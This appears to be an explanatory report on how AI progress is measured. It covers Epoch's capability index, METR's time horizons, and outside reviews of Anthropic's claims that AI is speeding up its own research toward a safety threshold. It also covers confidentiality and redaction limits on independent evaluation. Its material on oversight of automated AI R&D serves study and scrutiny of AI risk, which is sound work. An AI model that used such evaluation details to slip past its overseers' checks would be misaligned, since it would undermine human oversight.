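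Epoch AI estimated the rate of improvement by fitting two joined straight lines to the highest index score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

The 90% figure is valid because it compares two rates measured in the same points, so moving the scale's zero or changing its unit doesn't affect it. But it measures the increase in the speed of improvement, like a car going from 50 to 95 km/h, and doesn't show how much better the models became. With the invented slope of 0.2, a year's progress would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 5 at the old pace and 22 at the new one.

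The estimate is also rough. Only 17 models set a new record during the four years, and Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one on its two measures of fit about 90% and 80% of the time. So the pace probably did rise, but by an amount that is hard to pin down. (Epoch didn't try a smooth curve.)

The apparent acceleration in 2024 could also partly be the end of an unusually slow year. In Epoch's table, the best score rose by about 17 points between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point until the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the organisation's July newsletter, notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The early scores are too imprecise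 to settle whether a slow year explains part of the change. GLaM's interval, for example, runs from 89 to 116.

I'd expect the cause of the speed-up to be just as hard to identify.

Epoch links the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But its interval for when the change happened ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September.

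### The newest scores, and how they drift

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They note that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but that it is a single data point. The yearly rate of improvement depends on whether it is included. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by 24 points in 15 months, or 19 points a year. If the calculation stops the day before Fable 5.2's release, when Astra's 169 was the record, the rate is 15 points a year and there is no further acceleration.

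Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds a model or a benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 was at 166 in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Astra was at 169 by November. Subtracting Lee's figure for Astra from Fable 5.2's score would give a lead of eight points instead of five.

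Epoch has changed both the benchmarks and the statistical method behind its index this year. Epoch AI's mid-2026 description lists 41 benchmarks, and the July newsletter reports that seven newly tracked ones feed into the index. In the autumn, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) introduced it in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better-justified margins and compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Epoch can now also give the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Fable 5.1.

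### METR's tasks and the success curve

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

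An AI model then attempts each task several times. METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve that it fits to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%. The formula is nearly the same as Epoch's, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch infers it from AI models' scores.

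The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. It equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon, and is much shorter than *h*. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If β were 1.2, it would be nearly four hours. The 80% figure is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the models METR tests usually finish much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, so an employee who already knew the code might need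 far less time.

### From seven months to less than four

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the time horizon and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
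|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Revised | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new task set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days.

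METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not every four as Faisal says. Four months is closer to the January revision's figure for models since 2023.

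The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length could, for instance if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

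Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range between early 2023 and late 2024. Their later doublings were harder to achieve, so a steady doubling time would understate recent progress.

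### When the tasks run out

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and there is very little data for estimating a horizon near the length of the longest tasks. In January only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of those. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

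In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. It then tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Surprisingly, the horizon also fell, to 9 hours, when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. A better record on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled in the same experiment, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

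Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was at the limit of what METR could measure. METR tested an early version in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added the model to its page in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated to 87 hours for the same model, which is above the top of METR's interval.

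The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models did badly on the judgement tasks, so the horizon of a working week applies to work that a program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart similarly concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

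### Where the two series agree, and why they sometimes don't

When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 8.3 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 219 days, and 15.5 points a year to one every 118 days. Both are close to METR's figures for the earlier and later periods. Some agreement is to be expected, since the conversion came from comparing the two series.

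Astra allows a more recent check. METR's January revision gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes. Astra's index score of 169 is 19 points higher than GPT-5's. At five points per doubling, that is 3.8 doublings, which predicts a horizon of about 50 hours. Lee's earlier score of 166 predicts about 33 hours. Astra's reported horizon of a working week falls between the two, so the conversion rate has held up fairly well, but a three-point increase in the index score raises the predicted horizon by about half.

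The series differ more on the acceleration. Epoch applied the same method to both and found a 40% speed-up in METR's series starting in October 2024, and a 90% speed-up in its own index starting in April 2024. This difference could easily be noise, because each series has so few record-setting models. It could also be real, because METR's main series covers software and related work, while Epoch's index includes many other subjects. Lee's breakdown of Astra shows how much the subject matters, since the model led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering.

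Both series also depend on the quality of their tests. In October Mantell and Stewart reported that, of eight benchmarks Epoch had reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four lacked enough information for a verdict. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad test, but it can't remove an error that they share. If developers train their models for the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, scores will rise on all of them at once. Epoch acknowledges this problem and sees some evidence that it is worse for open-weight models. Alongside its own tests and independent leaderboards, Epoch also uses some scores that developers report, which may be selective.

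Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. It uses the same formula as Epoch's, but scores from the two versions can't be plotted on one chart because each score depends on all the other results in the fit. A company can include internal tests and unreleased models that Epoch has never seen. One model with an unusual pattern of scores can make a benchmark look easier or harder, which changes the score of every other model tested on it. A change of slope within Anthropic's version may still be informative, but outsiders would need the underlying scores to check it.

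The widest disagreement is with developers' measurements of their own staff's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted index scores to METR horizons at 80% success and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, which applies an approximate rate well beyond the models it was based on. But METR's own findings also support a gap, since the models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, so a forecast depends heavily on the kind of work it covers.

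### Nothing comparable for video

Nobody seems to publish a capability index or a time horizon for video models. Arena ratings are the nearest equivalent because they put many models on one scale, but they have no fixed tasks to keep that scale constant. Epoch's method can't use these ratings directly because it needs scores between 0 and 1, which is why Epoch excludes Elo-style tests.

An index built from scored video tests looks feasible. It would need the same models to appear in several benchmarks, and OmniVBench, VGI-Bench and ClayBench already all include Seedance 2.0. Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Adding older models would be harder, because nobody outside OpenAI can now run Sora 2 on a new test.

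Testers could build a time horizon for video by timing professional animators or film crews making each shot, then finding the length of job at which a model delivers an acceptable version half the time. Clip length would be a poor measure of difficulty, since 30 seconds of a still lake is easier than five seconds of a correct folk dance. Someone would also have to decide what counts as acceptable, a problem METR mostly avoids by choosing tasks that a program can mark.

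## Outside reviews of what labs say about their internal progress

Outsiders can test a lab's released models, but they can't time its staff, count its lines of code or try its unreleased models, so claims about how fast a lab is working rest on records that only the lab holds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several such claims in 2026. It also let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine some of the records.

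### What Anthropic published

Most of the figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June, according to Fortune (2026). The opening says that the average engineer now ships "8x as much code per quarter" as in 2021 to 2025, but a later passage compares the "typical" engineer in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose during 2025, so an eightfold rise over an average that includes 2025 would be a larger increase than the same rise over 2024.

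By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share doesn't measure speed, because engineers could have Claude write all their code without finishing any more work.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the figure's meaning is unclear. Taken literally, the figure implies that the company would be just as well off if its technical staff lost their AI tools but got four hours of work done in every hour.

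Anthropic also reports scored tests, including one in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another test, Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

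Anthropic gave a much lower figure for the speed of AI progress as a whole. Its system card for Mythos Preview, published in April and quoted by Kwa (2026), put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. The company thus reported three figures within about two months: eight times the code, four times the output per person and less than twice the speed of progress. All three could be true because they measure different things.

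### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Suppose a research project takes ten hours, half of it coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, those five hours shrink to about 38 minutes, but the other five remain. The project now takes a little over five and a half hours, which makes the whole about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The result depends heavily on the share of time that goes on coding:

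| Share of work that is coding | Overall speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Limit if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |

This calculation assumes that each project still needs the same amount of code. If so, engineers who finished 1.8 times as many projects would produce 1.8 times as much code, but Anthropic reports eight times as much. Its staff must be using far more code per project. Either the extra code helps their research or much of it is worth little.

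Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that most of it probably helps. Kwa used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which people can partly replace one kind of work with another:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, the amount of code grows eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Economists call this kind of gain from AI *uplift*.

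The estimate barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it's a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time to other tasks, so coding must have become about 23 times faster for them to produce so much code, and the uplift is 2.75. If it's a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding, so a speed-up of about five would be enough, and the uplift is 2.9. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and got 2.3 to 2.7.

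The estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. AI may write longer code for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code and an uplift of roughly 2. Staff may also write tools they wouldn't have written by hand, or code more because it has become fun.

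Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. At the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush replied that several modest effects could add up. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of the rest has little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Other readers pointed out that much of the new code is for products such as Anthropic's coding tool, which can make money without advancing research. One suggested asking an AI to delete every unnecessary line from samples of old human code and new AI code, then comparing how much was left. Anthropic could run that check and publish the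 result without revealing the code.

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. This could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's April statement, although 1.8 is too close to 2 to fit the phrase "well short" comfortably.

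### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey for the opposite purpose, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development. It relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR examined the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

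The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a safety threshold in or out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people still gave a higher answer than "Unlikely". After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

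The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all answered no without prompting, up to about one in six of the wider staff could still have disagreed.

METR concluded that the survey provided "little evidence" about the level of risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power.

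### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's distrust of such surveys comes partly from its own experiment. METR (2025) randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial used tools from early 2025, and developers have since had more practice with much better ones, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The misjudgement, a factor of about 1.4, is still relevant to surveys. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated by as much in March 2026, their actual gain would still have been 2.8-fold, rather than the fourfold they reported. There's no particular reason to expect the same error in a different group.

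METR (2026) later gathered new data on developers, but Kwa explains that it couldn't run a proper randomised comparison because developers had come to strongly prefer working with AI. If developers refuse to do without AI on the tasks where it helps most, the remaining tasks will understate its benefit.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May avoided this problem by relying on people's own estimates, which have the weakness that the trial had exposed. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast, but respondents said it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People would otherwise have skipped some of the work that AI speeds up most. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

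### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage from METR's summary that lists data on training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's own forecasts and analyses of its speed-up.

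Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Like Epoch AI's 90% figure, the doubling refers to the pace of improvement, not the models' ability.

The part of the evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, its scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

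When the calculation included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress at the time, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch's public index shows an even smaller change. Its top score has risen by 15 to 19 points a year since August 2025, compared with 15.5 before. Anthropic may have sped up more than the industry as a whole, or the doubling may partly reflect a slow period for the company before late 2025.

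METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part a year earlier. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to code, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

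The 80% matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed the threshold anyway, because the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

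By October, Anthropic's staff were also reporting much larger gains in their own speed, averaging about 12 times in informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | Staff's own working speed | October 2026 | Emoji votes |
| 8x | Code merged per engineer per day | April to June 2026 | Company records |
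| 4x | Research staff's own output | March 2026 | Poll of 130 people |
| About 2.5x | Researchers' effective speed, from coding tools alone | April to June 2026 | Kwa's model |
| About 2x | Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models | October 2026 | METR's judgement |

Cotra thinks the first and last rows are consistent. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up when researchers work faster, so doubling the overall pace requires finding better methods two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the necessary labour speed-up is about 10 times by now.

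Under the formula that Kwa used, by contrast, a 3.5-fold gain in labour is enough to double the speed of progress, and a 12-fold gain would make it almost four times as fast. Because the formulas differ so much, even if Anthropic's staff know exactly how much faster they work, nobody can yet convert that into a reliable rate of improvement for the models.

### What the access added, and what it cost

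METR saw models that the public didn't, and dated each one to when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding recent internal models made that explanation less likely and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so "about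 2" would have been more informative to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's access came with confidentiality terms. Anthropic could veto publication of the May review altogether, but it redacted nothing. In November it could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. It listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than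 would be ideal".

The redactions hide METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and the analysis behind its finding that there was no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. Readers can still see the index estimate and how it changes under other assumptions.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR saw, because it could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but reaching the safety threshold would bring unwelcome scrutiny. It's therefore hard to guess which way any selection of evidence by Anthropic would bias the result.

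Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish said that AI was making the company's research faster but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", in a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the findings harder to verify, but argued that the redacted details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. That is a reasonable concern about training methods. It's less obvious why it should apply to all the evidence about how much of the acceleration AI caused, but outsiders can't judge this without seeing what Anthropic removed.

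Nobody can repeat the assessment without Anthropic's permission. If the company releases the internal models, outsiders could test them and check part of the index estimate, but not the interviews or the records of how staff worked. A second evaluator with the same access could at least say whether it interpreted the hidden evidence the same way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other organisations the company already works with, SecureBio and Accenture, and reports early talks with several more. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people the company hadn't chosen read the full report.

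## Extrapolating from a few years of data

METR's time horizons go back to 2019, Epoch's index to 2021 and Arena's video ratings only to 2025. People forecast from a series like these by fitting a curve and extending it. Several curves usually fit a short series about equally well, but their forecasts for two years ahead can differ widely.

### Early growth and the missing ceiling

Suppose a quantity follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, and its first three yearly values are 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9. The second and third values are each about 2.5 to 2.6 times the one before, so a forecaster who had only these three values would reasonably assume a constant growth factor.

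| Year | True value | Forecast with constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 31 |
| 5 | 50 | 79 |
| 6 | 73 | 203 |
| 7 | 88 | 523 |

The first forecast is only 15% too high, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Two years later the forecast is nearly three times the true value.

Knowing that growth must level off doesn't help much, because the early values barely determine where. The values 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9 come from an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, rounded to one decimal place. An S-curve drawn exactly through the rounded values has a ceiling of about 151. If the third value were 11.5, the ceiling would be 71. At 12.1 it would be 330, and at 12.3 there would be no ceiling at all. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting S-curves to time horizons, which haven't yet shown any slowdown.

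The same thing happens with real data. In February 2026 Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, fitted several curves to 13 record-setting time horizons. An exponential fitted to the data since 2024, an accelerating exponential and an S-curve each explained about 98% of the variation. The accelerating curve reached tasks of 720 hours in March 2027 and the plain exponential in October 2027. The S-curve levelled off at about 410 hours, so it never got there. (METR later cut the newest of the 13 horizons from 14.5 hours to about 12.)

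Even a real plateau in scores may reflect the limits of the test rather than of the models. Benchmark scores often stall below 100% because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, contain errors. Together, the models Epoch had run on it had solved 87% of the problems. If scores on this benchmark level off around 90%, models may still be getting better at programming. A harder test can settle whether they are, as METR's longer tasks did for time horizons.

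### Three points and ten points

Two points determine a straight line, so fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how much the data scatter around it. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is then the estimate plus or minus 12.7 standard errors. With ten points there are eight degrees of freedom, and the multiplier falls to 2.3.

An index might rise by 14 points a year, with individual scores typically two points above or below the trend line. With three scores spread evenly over two years, a forecaster would get a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 32 points for the yearly rise, and so couldn't rule out that the index was falling. Ten evenly spaced scores over the same two years would narrow the interval to 12 to 16 points.

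Even the narrow interval understates the uncertainty in most forecasts. Its calculation assumes that the true path is a straight line and that the errors are independent, but successive record-holders often come from one model family and share its strengths. It also doesn't account for changes in how developers build models.

### Epoch's contest between eight curves

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly. When Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up, it therefore judged each curve on data that the curve hadn't seen. The April study used four measures:

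- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

To each of these Epoch fitted eight curves.

| Curve | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant pace |
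| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, a separate one for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break, whichever the data support better |
| Log-augmented line | Pace keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Level rises as a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | Pace grows by a constant factor |
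| Hyperbolic | Level becomes infinite on a particular date |

Since Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line on that measure already means exponential growth in hours.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth did the same but raised the score gradually from one record to the next, so that a busy month of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

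For each combination, Epoch fitted the curve to the data up to some date, predicted the later scores, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each date. To check how secure each winner was, it dropped single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time, and counted how often another curve came first.

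Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split fit best across those three, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as the others. But on any one measure several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters more for longer forecasts. A hyperbola and a pair of straight lines can be almost indistinguishable six months ahead but diverge later, because the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

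The winning curve also relies on information that a real forecaster wouldn't have had. Epoch's tests on its index start in June 2024, but the first reasoning models came out that September, so nobody in June could have drawn the second line. Epoch acknowledges that the label "reasoning model" is also a little loose, because developers began using more computing power on each answer and training more heavily by trial and error (reinforcement learning) within the same few months.

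A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change of pace.

Epoch warns against applying the result to everything AI does. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all.

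### Choices that change the slope

The start date of the data matters most. METR's calculated doubling times for its horizons range from 196 days, using data since 2019, to 89 days, using data since 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 13-fold at the first rate and nearly 300-fold at the second.

Epoch's index is steadier, but short windows still mislead. In data running to August 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for other models. Thirteen reasoning models had set records. Joining different pairs of them gives very different rates:

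| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, Sept 2024 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15 |
| o3, Apr 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Apr 2026 | 21 |

Somebody writing in October 2025 could have reported that progress had halved, and somebody writing the following April that it had tripled.

Revenue growth is a more extreme example. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. If that rate continued, the company's revenue would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028.

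Uneven releases cause trouble as well, because the best score moves only when somebody launches a better model. If Epoch's 14-point line continued to 9 November 2026, it would reach about 168. That forecast was almost exactly right until Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 that day, and then it was suddenly about five months behind. (Epoch's change of method in the meantime made little difference.)

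Counting only record-setting models keeps cheap, small models from lowering the trend line, but it leaves very few data points. It also favours lucky scores, because a model that sets a record by happening to do well on the chosen tests stays in the series, while an equally capable model with an unlucky score is left out.

Some models are missing from the series. In May 2026, METR's page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those without a measured horizon. When METR revised its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

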